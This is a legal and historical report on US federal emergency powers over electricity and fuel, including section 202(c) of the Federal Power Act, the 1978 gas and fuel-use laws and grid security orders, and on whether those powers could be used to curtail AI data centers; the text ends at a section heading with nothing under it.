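# Federal emergency powers over electricity and their use on AI data centers

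## What section 202(c) says and who runs the grid

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Secretary of Energy issue temporary orders about generating and moving electricity during a war or an emergency. Congress passed it in 1935, and its main wording has not changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In recent decades officials used it mostly during short crises such as hurricanes and heat waves. The Department of Energy (DOE) began using it in May 2025 to keep power plants open past their planned closing dates, and in January 2026 to let grid operators, the bodies that balance supply and demand in a region, move data centers onto their own generators during shortages. In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out one of the power plant orders and narrowed what counts as an emergency.

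AI companies train their models in data centers. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips, at one site or several linked sites, that a developer uses together to train one model. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) generally defines a large load as a customer that draws more than 20 megawatts (MW). Frontier clusters are well above that threshold, and the biggest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. Whether federal emergency powers could apply to such a cluster depends first on who controls the delivery of electricity from power plants to customers, and then on what the 1935 wording of section 202(c) allows.

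### Who does what

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and a local utility's distribution lines take it to homes and businesses at lower voltage. In some states one company owns all of this, while in others separate companies own the plants and the wires. Very large customers often connect directly to the transmission lines, and some build a power plant on site.

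The grid stores little electricity, so supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out a whole region.

The grid operator's job is to prevent that. PJM covers all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, MISO covers the central states, SPP the Great Plains and parts of the West, and ERCOT most of Texas. Two technical titles recur in the documents: a Balancing Authority keeps generation and demand equal in its area, and a Reliability Coordinator has the widest view of the system and the highest authority over its safe operation. PJM is both, as the Secretary noted in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), an emergency order for a hot spell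 in May 2026.

Grid operators mostly do not own the equipment they direct. If PJM decides that a district must lose power, a utility opens the switches. DOE's May 2026 order relied on the same chain of command, authorizing PJM to call on its transmission owners and distribution companies to carry out the order.

Several government and quasi-government bodies oversee the operators. FERC, an independent federal agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid. State utility commissions regulate retail service and oversee most planning for resource adequacy, which means enough generation to meet expected demand with a margin. DOE has a small role. The National Law Review describes section 202(c) as the department's only direct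 authority over electricity generation.

### Why plants and retail service belong to the states

The split between federal and state authority grew out of a 1927 Supreme Court case. Rhode Island's utility commission had tried to raise the price at which a Rhode Island company sold power to a utility in Attleboro, Massachusetts. The Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of that interstate wholesale sale (a sale to a company that will resell the power), and no federal agency had the authority to do so either. In 1935 Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and otherwise tried to preserve the states' existing authority. It also expressly withheld federal authority over facilities that generate electricity, except where the Act provides otherwise.

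The states, in consultation with utilities and grid operators, decide which power plants companies build, expand or shut. When Consumers Energy wanted to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, the Michigan Public Service Commission and MISO both approved the plan. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes years of planning and approval from every relevant state and federal regulator and grid operator. About a week before the closing date, DOE ordered the plant to keep running. The appeals court decided the case over that order in September 2026.

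A data center that buys from a utility is a retail customer, so states mainly control the terms of its service, including any clause that lets the utility interrupt it. JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* explains how FERC divided authority over data centers beside power plants in PJM. FERC oversees the connection of generators to the facilities it regulates and the rates for interstate transmission, while the states keep exclusive jurisdiction over the specific terms of retail sales. In October 2025, DOE pressed FERC to consider a larger role in connecting large loads. The law firm White & Case reports that when FERC acted in June 2026, it expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over those connections.

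Texas is a partial exception. ERCOT's grid has so few links to its neighbors that FERC does not regulate its wholesale market, though DOE has issued section 202(c) orders there several times.

### The wording of the power

Section 202(c), in Title 16 (Conservation) of the U.S. Code, gives the emergency power to "the Commission", originally the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor. When Congress created DOE in 1977, it moved this power to the new Secretary of Energy without rewriting the section, so "the Commission" here now means the Secretary.

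The two subsections before it deal with the same problem by gentler means. Under section 202(a), federal regulators encourage utilities to coordinate voluntarily within regions. Under 202(b), FERC can order a utility to connect its lines to another company's and sell or exchange power, but with limits that 202(c) lacks. A state commission or an electricity company must first apply, and FERC must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Congress also barred FERC from using 202(b) to make a utility enlarge its power plants or to force a sale that would impair service to the utility's own customers.

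**War.** While the United States is engaged in a war, the Secretary can issue orders without first determining that a shortage or other emergency exists. The section does not define "war" or require a formal declaration. But the same sentence that grants this wartime power ties orders to what "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest", so one could argue that a wartime order must still address some emergency.

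**Emergency.** In peacetime the Secretary has to determine that an emergency exists because of one of these:

- a sudden increase in demand for electricity
- a shortage of electricity
- a shortage of facilities to generate or transmit it
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants
- "other causes"

The last two words, "other causes," seem best read narrowly, though they could be read to cover almost any national danger with some connection to electricity. Under a common rule of interpretation, a general term at the end of a list covers things of the same kind as the specific ones. A cyberattack that disables power plants would then qualify because it leaves people short of electricity, but a danger unrelated to supply would not. "Other causes" widens the list of things that can bring about an emergency, but there must still be an emergency. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United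 States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also tied the power to supply by requiring DOE to identify a danger of serious harm from too little electricity that needs a prompt response from DOE itself, not from the states.

**Procedure.** The Secretary can act on a complaint or on his own initiative, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The process can take as little as a day, as when PJM requested the May 2026 order on Sunday, May 17, and received it on Monday.

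**What the Secretary can order.** The Secretary can order "temporary connections" between systems that normally stay apart, such as the links DOE has authorized between the main Texas grid and its neighbors. The Secretary can also order generation (running a power plant), delivery (supplying power to a recipient), interchange (trading power between neighboring systems) and transmission (carrying power over high-voltage lines).

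The Congressional Research Service reads this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the system operates, which may be right about the supply side. But every item on the list is a way of getting electricity to somebody, and the list doesn't mention disconnecting a customer or capping its consumption. DOE could argue that the Secretary chooses "such" delivery as best meets the emergency, and that choosing some deliveries means refusing others. Past orders offer little support for that argument. The Congressional Research Service found none on DOE's website that told a generator to reduce its output, let alone a customer to reduce its use.

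**Payment.** Companies affected by an order first try to agree on terms. If they fail, the government can set "just and reasonable" terms, including compensation, after a hearing. The hearing may take place before or after the order takes effect, so power can start flowing before payment is settled. Under DOE's rules, the department sets the conditions of service and sends rate disputes to FERC.

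### The 2015 amendment

For eighty years, the section had no provision for cases where a DOE order required a power plant to run but an environmental permit forbade it. Congress added four paragraphs in December 2015 to address that conflict.

If an order may conflict with a federal, state or local environmental law, DOE must limit it to the hours necessary to meet the emergency, keep it consistent with environmental law as far as practicable, and minimize environmental harm. Such an order expires after at most 90 days. DOE can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and Congress set no limit on the number of renewals. At each renewal, DOE must consult the federal agency with the relevant environmental expertise and adopt the conditions that agency considers necessary. DOE can omit a condition that would keep the order from adequately addressing the emergency, but it must publicly explain why.

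In return, companies got protection from liability under environmental law. An act or omission necessary to comply with the order, including voluntary compliance, does not count as a violation of that law or expose the company to civil or criminal liability or a citizen suit under it. If a court later sets the order aside, the company keeps this protection for what it did while the order was in force.

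The 90-day limit applies only to section 202(c) orders that may conflict with environmental rules. Congress set no fixed expiry date for other 202(c) orders, but H.R. 7977, a bill before the current Congress, would limit all of them to 90 days. The 2015 liability protection covers only environmental law, so a utility that broke a supply contract to obey DOE would need another defense.

### DOE's 1981 rules

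DOE's 1981 regulations for the section, *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity*, are still in force and appear in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. They define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which can result from bad weather, equipment failure, a sudden rise in demand, trouble getting fuel, or a regulator's decision to prohibit the use of a facility.

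DOE accepted that a foreseeable shortage, in which bad planning or a failure to build leaves supply insufficient for long periods, "can result in an emergency". But it expected a utility in that position to make firm arrangements until new facilities were available, so that it would not need a continuing emergency order. Contract disputes generally do not qualify as emergencies unless the loss of service is imminent.

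This compromise came out of a debate about incentives, which DOE recorded in the Federal Register's *Rules and Regulations* (1981). Dow Chemical thought the draft definition would weaken utilities' incentive to plan because it included problems within their control. The Northwest Power Pool worried that utilities sure of federal help would hesitate to pay for their own plants. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, suggested limiting orders to a set period, such as 30 days, with mandatory hearings before any extension. Instead of adopting that limit, DOE expanded the definition and explained that a utility could rely on the rules during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

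Defenders of an order to keep an old plant open can cite the sentence under which inadequate planning can result in an emergency. Opponents can cite the expectation that the utility will fix the problem, and DOE's statement that it did not intend the rules to replace prudent planning. I think most readers would agree that opponents have the stronger argument when the orders are renewed every 90 days with no end in sight.

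An applicant for an order must supply 30 days of data on peak demand and power purchases, and report the status of its interruptible customers, who have agreed to lose service when supply runs short. It must describe its steps to reduce load and its attempts to buy power voluntarily, and show that without help it cannot keep serving its firm customers, who have made no such agreement. DOE also expects an applicant to cut off its own customers before any neighbor that sends it power has to cut off customers. No application is needed when the Secretary acts on his own initiative.

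The rules apply to any "entity" that owns or operates generation, transmission or distribution, and DOE listed utilities, government agencies, municipalities and cooperatives as entities. After the American Hospital Association objected to the draft, DOE said the regulations exempted hospitals and industrial cogenerators, which are factories that produce both power and useful heat. That exemption does not settle how far the statute reaches, but it is in some tension with DOE's 2026 orders on backup generators at data centers, whose owners are not utilities either.

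### What operators do before they cut anyone off

Grid operators have their own emergency procedures, which resolve most shortages without a federal order. NERC standard EOP-011-4 requires each Balancing Authority to keep an operating plan for shortages. The copy of the standard posted by PJM (2026) includes duties to notify the Reliability Coordinator of current and projected conditions, request an alert, and manage generating resources. Only a Reliability Coordinator can declare an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), on its own judgment or at the request of a Balancing Authority that is running short of power.

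The alert has three levels. The steps for levels 2 and 3 below come from MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022).

| Level | Condition | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|
| EEA 1 | The operator has committed all available generation and is concerned about keeping its reserves | Bring remaining generators online; stop non-firm sales to other regions |
| EEA 2 | The operator can no longer meet expected demand by ordinary means | Use demand management programs and contingency reserves; buy emergency energy; appeal to the public; prepare to shed firm load |
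| EEA 3 | Cutting off firm customers is imminent or under way | Shed firm load, with rolling outages in a defined area |

A Reliability Coordinator can skip levels because the sudden loss of a large plant may leave no time for the early steps. When there is time, the Balancing Authority must use all available resources before it requests level 3, which means running every generator that can start in time and calling on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand.

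PJM's preparations in May 2026 followed this pattern. It recalled power plants and lines from maintenance where it could, issued a level 1 alert and projected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak. DOE's order then let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to switch to backup generation as a last resort before or during level 3. PJM planned to do this before interrupting any firm load, but after using all its other tools except voltage reduction and the services that steady the grid's frequency.

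Load shedding can be manual or automatic. Operators shed load manually by instructing utilities to disconnect blocks of customers, often in rotation so that no district loses power for long. Automatic relays disconnect customers when frequency or voltage falls too low, and they act faster than an official could sign an order.

Federal law limits how operators and utilities choose whom to cut. Since 1978, section 202(g) has directed federal regulators to require utilities to keep contingency plans for shortages. Those plans must give due consideration to public health, safety and welfare, and treat the people a utility serves "without undue prejudice or disadvantage". A utility would find it easier to defend putting a hospital ahead of a warehouse than singling out one data center for reasons unrelated to the shortage.

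## Emergency orders from 1935 to 2024

Congress wrote section 202(c) with the power shortages of the First World War in mind. In 1915, two years before the United States joined the war, factories around Buffalo and Niagara Falls used up the area's spare electricity filling orders for Britain, France and Russia. War production also used up Pittsburgh's spare electricity. Klass and Owen describe rolling blackouts across the industrial belt while power elsewhere went unused because few lines connected one city's system to the next.

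Much of the federal response dealt with fuel. A 1917 law gave President Wilson broad control over food and fuel, and the new Fuel Administration fixed coal prices and banned heating certain buildings on Mondays. The War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, asked Congress for a bill giving the president control over existing electricity systems and the power to develop new generation, but Congress did not pass it. After the war, Colonel Charles Keller investigated the shortages for the Secretary of War, and his main recommendation was to connect the regions so that they could share power.

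The Senate committee that reported the 1935 bill described section 202(c) as a temporary power "to avoid a repetition of the conditions during the last war". The committee also mentioned droughts, apparently because of shortages in California between 1918 and 1920. *The New Reliability Override* (Rolsma 2025) describes the provision as a way to force "fractious utilities" to work together in a war or natural disaster.

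### Wartime orders to connect and supply

The Congressional Research Service cites Rolsma's count of 29 uses before 2000, of which 22 were associated with the Second World War, many of them in a single month. In 1941 the Southeast depended on hydroelectric dams, and its aluminum and metal alloy plants were expanding for defense. Time magazine reported that year that the region had received half its normal rainfall. Leland Olds, chairman of the Federal Power Commission, estimated that the Southeast would be 1,000 MW short before the end of the year.

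In June 1941 the Commission declared an emergency in the region, citing a sudden increase in demand from defense production, and by Klass and Owen's count issued ten orders on the same day. It had to declare an emergency to issue them because the United States was not yet at war.

Most of the June orders required neighboring utilities to connect their systems. One required a 110,000-volt circuit between New Orleans Public Service and the Mississippi Power Company. Another required a line from a Duke Power substation to one owned by the Carolina Aluminum Company, and a separate order required Carolina Aluminum to generate and deliver a continuous supply from its own hydroelectric plants. The Commission gave orders to a manufacturer that owned power plants as early as 1941, which is relevant to whether DOE can give orders to data centers that own generators.

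Later wartime orders sometimes named the customer who would benefit. In November 1941 the Commission told southeastern companies to deliver up to 10 MW for the Pittsburgh Metallurgical Company, which made war products. In December it ordered a connection between Virginia and Maryland, partly to supply a new War Department office building, presumably the Pentagon. In 1943 it told the Washington Water Power Company to deliver electricity for War Department facilities in the Pacific Northwest.

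A lawyer defending a modern order against a customer would probably cite these cases, because sending scarce power to one customer can leave less for others. But none of the orders in Klass and Owen's list names a customer who must lose power. The list also includes the June 1941 declaration of emergency and a recommendation to the public as uses of the section, so there were probably slightly fewer than 22 binding wartime orders.

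### How the government rationed electricity in 1942

Federal officials planned to limit demand. In his *Letter on Electric Power in the Event of War Emergency* (1940), President Franklin Roosevelt asked Olds to have the Commission plan for "curtailment of less essential loads" along with emergency connections between systems. A year later, Time reported that the Commission and Commonwealth & Southern, a private power company, were working out a rationing system for the Southeast that would start on June 16. Atlanta had stopped playing night baseball, and many towns had dimmed their street lights.

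In June 1941, the Commission itself asked public and private users across the Southeast to use less electricity but did not order them to. This statement is the recommendation in Klass and Owen's list.

At Niagara Falls the limits were binding, and they came from a different agency. On February 27, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed industrial mobilization, issued Limitation Order L-46. The text in the Federal Register (1942) covers four utilities in the Niagara area and mainly concerns their 25-cycle power, an older form of alternating current that many factories there still used. The utilities first had to run their own equipment fully and pool it. If they were still short, they had to reduce deliveries in this order:

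1. Customers with their own generators had to run them at maximum capability before they could accept any more 25-cycle power.
2. Other customers had to stay within a quota. Hospitals, police, railways, telephone systems, waterworks and military sites were exempt, and so were plants that made only listed war goods such as aircraft, ammunition and aluminum.
3. If the shortage continued, two of the utilities had to cut a list of named industrial customers by an equal percentage as far as practicable, but never below a minimum set for each one.

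The named customers included the Carborundum Company and Hooker Electrochemical. The largest base demand on the list was about 138 MW, nearly seven times the 20 MW threshold FERC now generally uses for a large load. The rule about customers' own generators also resembles DOE's 2026 orders on data centers.

L-46 bound customers as well as utilities. A factory that drew more than its quota violated the order, and the Board could bar a willful violator from receiving any electricity. Customers could appeal on grounds of unreasonable hardship. The order also exempted customers on one part of the Buffalo system if cutting them would not free any power for the rest of the network. In a sudden emergency, the utilities could ignore the sequence and cut any customer, as far as their contracts allowed, but they had to return to the sequence as soon as they safely could.

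The War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-46 citing section 2(a) of Public Law 671, a 1940 defense law that Congress amended in 1941, rather than section 202(c). The Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) places limitation orders among those issued under its "priorities power", which the Board also used to direct scarce materials to war production.

The Federal Power Act appears in L-46 only in provisions that left the Commission's decisions in place. The Niagara Falls Power Company still had to follow the Commission's rules on taking water from the river, and the limits on new deliveries did not apply to power the Commission had allotted from an emergency diversion. In September 1941, the Commission allowed the company to take more water, which Klass and Owen list as a use of section 202(c). The Commission thus used section 202(c) to increase the power supply at Niagara, while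 the Board rationed it under another law.

### Few orders after the war

From 1944 until DOE took over the power in 1977, the Commission issued seven orders, all of which connected systems or strengthened existing connections. Some gave permission to companies that wanted to connect without coming under federal regulation. For example, a 1948 order in Texas and a 1951 order for Wisconsin and Illinois let companies join their systems without changing their legal status.

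Several of these temporary connections lasted for years. The 1947 Pacific Northwest order lasted eight years, a 1966 Georgia order lasted almost six, and orders in Kentucky (1967) and Cleveland (1972) had no stated end date. Defenders of a long emergency order today could cite these orders, but they gave systems backup power, which intrudes much less than making a company run a plant it wants to close.

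The Commission declined to use the section after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when oil-burning power plants on the East Coast risked running short of fuel. The utility Richmond Power & Light wanted the Commission to order transfers of power from coal plants in the Midwest to the East, an idea known as "coal by wire". The Commission set up a voluntary program instead. The D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in 1978, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Richmond argued that dependence on imported oil was a continuing emergency. The court answered that section 202(c) deals with "temporary" emergencies, "epitomized by wartime disturbances", and did not fault the Commission for finding no solution in it.

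Klass and Owen's list has no orders between March 1972 and December 2000, so it shows no use of the section during the coal strikes of the 1970s either. The early record is harder to check because DOE's website covers only the years from 2000. But officials chose not to stretch the power during a national fuel shortage, the sort of event in which they might have tried.

### California and the Northeast blackout

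DOE first used the section in December 2000, when California was short of power because of facility breakdowns, low water levels and a volatile market. DOE ordered certain companies to generate, deliver and transmit electricity whenever the state's grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), asked for it. The first order lasted seven days, and the Congressional Research Service records that DOE extended its response into 2001.

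The next two cases involved the Cross-Sound Cable, a transmission line between Connecticut and New York. In August 2002 DOE ordered the grid operators of New York and New England to require the cable's owner to operate it. That order lasted 47 days. DOE issued the same order after the August 2003 blackout, at first for 18 days, and later extended it into 2004.

In these cases DOE was still making companies share power across a boundary, as Congress intended in 1935. Klass and Owen write that before May 2025 DOE acted only when a utility, a state or a grid operator formally asked it to. Their list omits who requested the California and Cross-Sound Cable orders but includes the requester for most later ones.

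### Two long cases in Virginia

Mirant planned to stop running its Potomac River power plant in Virginia, just outside Washington, in 2005, and the District of Columbia Public Service Commission asked DOE to step in. DOE found that a shutdown would probably cause outages, and that December it ordered Mirant to keep the plant operating. With renewals, the order lasted 558 days.

Klass and Owen argue that the 2025 orders stopping particular plants from retiring have no historical precedent. The Potomac River case, which is on their own list, seems to be at least a partial precedent, because DOE made the owner keep running a plant that the owner had planned to shut down. But a local regulator had asked for that order, and DOE tied it to a specific risk of outages. The Congressional Research Service classes the event as a shortage of transmission facilities, which new lines could fix. In Michigan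 in 2025, by contrast, the state regulator and the grid operator had both approved the closure that DOE stopped.

In June 2017 PJM asked DOE to let two other coal units in Virginia keep running although they did not meet federal limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. The region needed them until a new transmission line was finished. DOE's order took effect on June 16, 2017, and the last renewal expired on March 8, 2019, after 630 days, or seven consecutive 90-day periods. As of October 1, 2026, this was the longest event that the Congressional Research Service had identified among the orders on DOE's website.

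### Permission to exceed pollution limits

By 2017, the typical order had shifted to letting power plants exceed their pollution limits, which grid operators facing blackouts had begun asking DOE to allow. Rolsma attributes this shift to new strains on the grid and to the 2015 amendment, which protected companies from environmental liability when they followed an order. The companies receiving these orders usually wanted to run the plants, and the orders removed a legal obstacle.

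The first order after the amendment came in April 2017 and lasted 90 days. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, it let the Grand River Dam Authority, a state-owned utility in Oklahoma, keep running a coal unit that faced a federal deadline to install pollution controls or shut down. Fire and flooding had disabled two other units.

From 2020 to 2024 DOE issued nine such orders for extreme weather, all of them on request. The lengths come from Klass and Owen.

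| Event | Requester | Length |
|---|---|---|
| California heat, September 2020 | CAISO | 8 days |
| Winter Storm Uri, February 2021 | ERCOT | 5 days |
| California heat, September 2021 | CAISO | 60 days |
| California heat, September 2022 | CAISO | 7 days |
| California heat, September 2022 | Balancing Authority of Northern California | 7 days |
| Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022 | ERCOT | 36.5 hours |
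| Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022 | PJM | 30.5 hours |
| Texas heat, September 2023 | ERCOT | 26.5 hours |
| Hurricane Milton, October 2024 | Duke Energy Florida | 3 days |

During Winter Storm Uri, DOE let ERCOT run certain generators at maximum capacity despite their emission and permit limits. Texas still suffered long blackouts, but ERCOT ordered the customer cutoffs under its own procedures.

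The September 2023 order shows how narrow these permissions could be. It applied only during the four hours of each of two days when ERCOT expected the highest demand, within the 26.5 hours in the table. It covered one coal unit and 16 gas units, which could exceed their limits on releases such as sulfur dioxide, mercury and wastewater only if the grid needed their power. The Congressional Research Service found no shorter order on DOE's website.

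DOE also used the section after hurricanes in Texas. It let CenterPoint Energy, the Houston utility, connect to other systems while crews restored power after Rita in 2005, Ike in 2008 and Laura in 2020. Those orders lasted 34 to 48 days.

### Whether any order cut off a customer

The Congressional Research Service lists 16 events with section 202(c) orders from 2000 through 2024, and 23 more from January 2025 to October 1, 2026. It describes the 2000 to 2024 orders as directing generators to run when needed or connecting the main Texas grid to its neighbors. The Cross-Sound Cable orders did neither, but they also moved power to people who were short of it.

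Klass and Owen's list, which goes back to 1941, contains no order to disconnect a customer or cap its consumption. The closest entry is the June 1941 recommendation. The list describes each order in only a sentence or two, so it could omit a condition about customers in an older order, but it would be unlikely to omit an order whose main purpose was to disconnect a customer.

DOE has rarely had a reason to try issuing such an order, because utilities and grid operators can already shed load themselves, so the absence of one does not prove that DOE lacks the power. The events of 1942 are stronger evidence that it does. Federal officials wanted binding wartime limits on named industrial customers, but they used a different statute even though section 202(c) had been law for more than six years. However, the War Production Board ran rationing under its own legal authority, so its choice may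 reflect that division of responsibility more than anyone's view of what section 202(c) allowed.

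## Other federal emergency powers over fuel and the grid, 1978 to 2015

In 1942 the government rationed electricity at Niagara Falls under a defense law. Congress later passed energy laws that could also limit the power available to a large customer, mostly by controlling fuel. Three of them, dating from November 9, 1978, give the President emergency powers over gas, oil and coal. In December 2015 Congress added a power to protect the grid from attacks and solar storms.

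The fuel powers matter because many AI sites burn natural gas in their own turbines. A utility cannot cut off power to a site that has no grid connection, but the site still needs gas to run its turbines.

### Who can lose gas in a shortage

Two of the 1978 laws work together. Title III of the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 lets the President direct scarce gas to the users who need it most, and section 607 of the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act lets the President prohibit certain plants from burning gas.

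Both powers require the President to declare a natural gas supply emergency. The President must find that a severe gas shortage exists or is imminent, nationally or in one region, and that it endangers the supply for high-priority uses. The President must also find that alternatives have been exhausted as far as practicable and that the powers are reasonably necessary. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be extended any number of times.

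A shortage of electricity alone would not qualify. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (1982), a memorandum for Congress, similarly concluded that the power to allocate gas would probably be unavailable in an oil shortage unless there was also a significant shortage of gas.

President Carter delegated most of this authority in 1980. Under his executive order, which the U.S. Code's *Miscellaneous provisions* reprints, the President still declares, extends and ends the emergency, but the Secretary of Energy issues the orders. The Secretary also decides some of the questions about who has priority. Congress defined a high-priority use as any of these:

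- gas used in a home
- gas used in a commercial establishment that takes less than 50 Mcf on a peak day (one Mcf is 1,000 cubic feet)
- any other use, if cutting it would endanger life, health or the maintenance of physical property

A 100 MW gas plant running all day burns roughly 20,000 Mcf, about 400 times the commercial limit. The turbines at an AI site would therefore have priority only if the Secretary decided that cutting their gas would endanger life, health or property. That decision would be much easier to justify for a plant that supplies a city than for one that supplies a training cluster.

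**Plants that the government can forbid to burn gas.** Section 607 appears in the U.S. Code as *Emergency conversion of utilities and other facilities* (2022). It applies to "any electric powerplant or major fuel-burning installation", but the government must first determine three things:

- The plant could burn petroleum products on September 1, 1977, or at any time since, without damaging its equipment or interfering with its operation.
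- The order could free significant quantities of gas, before the emergency ends, for a high-priority user served by an interstate pipeline.
- Petroleum products will be available to the plant for as long as the order lasts.

Under the Fuel Use Act, the third 1978 law, a power plant generates electricity for sale or exchange, while an installation can be a boiler, turbine or engine that serves its owner. To qualify as either, a single unit generally has to be able to burn 100 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 10 MW, though smaller units at one site can qualify together.

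An order could thus apply to large turbines at an AI site if they can run on oil, whether the developer or an outside company owns them. A turbine built only for gas is exempt. Diesel backup generators elsewhere on the site probably do not change that, because they do not let the turbine itself burn diesel.

Even a turbine that receives an order can keep running on oil, since the government has to establish that the turbine will have it. The order can limit the rate of gas use instead of banning it, and it must allow gas for ignition, startup, testing and keeping the flame stable. A company can ask only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to block an order before a final judgment.

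**How the government reallocates gas.** Under Title III the government has to try milder measures first:

1. It authorizes pipelines and gas utilities to buy emergency supplies under contracts of up to four months, which it can renew.
2. If purchases are unlikely to be enough, it allocates the gas that section 607 orders have freed.
3. If high-priority users are still short, it allocates gas from interstate pipelines. A governor must first report a shortage that the state cannot handle under its own laws.
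4. As a last resort, it takes gas that certain users bought directly from a producer and that a pipeline carries for them under a special federal certificate.

Congress gave extra protection to user-owned gas, but not to gas used for generating electricity. An AI company that bought gas from a producer to run its turbines therefore could not insist that the government take other pipeline gas first.

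A data center could also lose its gas if its own supplier needs allocated gas. Before a pipeline or gas utility can receive an allocation, it must order an end to all its deliveries for uses without high priority and stop them as far as practicable. An AI site that bought from that company would be cut off whether or not its turbines could burn oil. This is probably the most direct way the 1978 gas laws could stop an on-site power plant, but it would be poorly suited to targeting a single site because the supplier has to stop all such deliveries.

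The power to allocate pipeline gas covers interstate pipelines with federal certificates, so it probably would not apply to a Texas site supplied entirely within the state. Congress seems to have known about such gaps, because it asked for a study, due by June 1979, of whether the government needed authority over the remaining gas. The government also cannot make a pipeline carry more than its available capacity.

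Those who give up gas under an allocation order receive compensation meant to cover their losses in full. A company that breaks a contract to comply with the order has a defense in court, which Congress did not provide for section 202(c) orders.

Some natural gas priorities apply even without a presidential declaration. *Natural gas for essential industrial process and feedstock uses*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Energy to write a rule protecting those uses when an interstate pipeline runs short. High-priority users and essential agriculture rank ahead of these industrial uses. Gas that generates power for servers probably falls into none of these groups, so a pipeline could cut it off early.

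No president appears to have declared a gas supply emergency under either law. The Justice Department's 1982 discussion of the fuel powers reports no use of them.

### What remains of the Fuel Use Act

Congress passed the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act to move large plants from gas and oil to coal and other fuels. One purpose listed in *Public Law 95-620* (1978) was to encourage owners to modernize or replace gas or oil plants that could not switch fuels. In 1987 Congress repealed the Act's main restrictions on gas in new power plants but kept the emergency powers in section 404, which remain in the current U.S. Code under *Emergency authorities*.

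Section 404 lets the President allocate coal to power plants and large installations during certain fuel shortages. The President can also forbid any of these plants to use natural gas, petroleum or both as a primary energy source, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

The ban on gas or oil requires the President to declare a "severe energy supply interruption". As the Department of Justice gave the definition in 1982, this is a national energy shortage that meets all of these conditions:

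- It is an emergency of significant scope and duration, or is likely to become one.
- It may do major harm to national safety or the national economy.
- It results from an interruption in imported petroleum, from sabotage or from an act of God, or is likely to.

Rapid growth in data center demand is not one of those causes. A cyberattack that shut down several major pipelines could count as sabotage, but the resulting shortage would have to be national and likely to last.

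Once the President has declared an interruption, section 404 is potentially harsher than section 607 because it does not require that the plant be able to burn another fuel. Read literally, it would let the President forbid a gas-only turbine to burn gas, which would shut it down. The owner could argue that Congress meant the section for plants with another fuel available. The Justice Department's memorandum gives that argument some support by listing the ban among the government's "fuel switching" powers.

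Congress kept this power under closer control than the gas powers. The President cannot delegate the authority to issue an order and must report any order to Congress within five days of issuing it. An order lasts for 90 days or until the interruption ends, whichever comes first. To extend it, the President must send Congress a new order for review. As with the gas laws, no president is known to have used section 404.

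In 1979 Congress addressed demand more directly with the Emergency Energy Conservation Act. As the Justice Department described it in 1982, the Act let the President set conservation targets for any energy source, nationally and state by state. States would then write plans to reduce public and private use, and the President could impose a federal plan on a state that did too little.

The Secretary could reject a state plan that put an "unreasonably disproportionate share" of the burden on one class of industry. A plan aimed only at data centers would probably have failed that test. It is unclear whether the government could still use this law.

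### The grid security emergency

Congress created section 215A of the Federal Power Act on December 4, 2015, in the same transportation law that amended section 202(c). It allows emergency orders when an attack or a solar storm threatens the grid. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, a grid security emergency is the occurrence or imminent danger of one of these:

- **An electronic attack or solar storm.** The cause must be a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a device that can disable electronics), or a geomagnetic storm. It must disrupt devices or networks essential to the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, with significant adverse effects on that reliability.
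- **A direct physical attack.** The target must be critical electric infrastructure, and the attack must have significant adverse effects on its reliability.

Critical electric infrastructure means parts of the bulk-power system whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The bulk-power system is roughly the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, excluding local distribution lines. Section 215A also protects "defense critical" infrastructure, which supplies facilities the Secretary of Energy has designated as critical to national defense and vulnerable to a loss of outside power. A heat wave or a shortage of power plants does not qualify as a grid security emergency, however severe.

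The President has to identify the emergency in a written directive or determination and promptly notify Congress. The Secretary can then issue orders without notice or a hearing. If time allows, the Secretary first consults FERC, NERC, the affected companies and the relevant authorities in Canada and Mexico.

An order expires after at most 15 days. Congress set no limit on how many times the Secretary can reissue it, but each renewal lasts at most 15 days and requires the President to determine in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required.

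Congress gave DOE 180 days, until about the start of June 2016, to write procedures for issuing these orders quickly. The Department of Energy (2018) published its final procedures about 19 months late. No president is known to have declared a grid security emergency.

Section 215A lets the Secretary order whatever "emergency measures" the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the protected infrastructure, whereas section 202(c) lists the kinds of order the Secretary can issue. Disconnecting a customer fits section 215A's wording more easily than section 202(c)'s list, but only if it would help the grid. A danger from an AI model would not justify an order unless it threatened the grid.

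Companies that comply get the environmental liability protection of section 202(c), and their compliance does not count as a violation of the Federal Power Act or NERC's standards. These protections do not cover grossly negligent conduct.

### Whether a data center is a "user"

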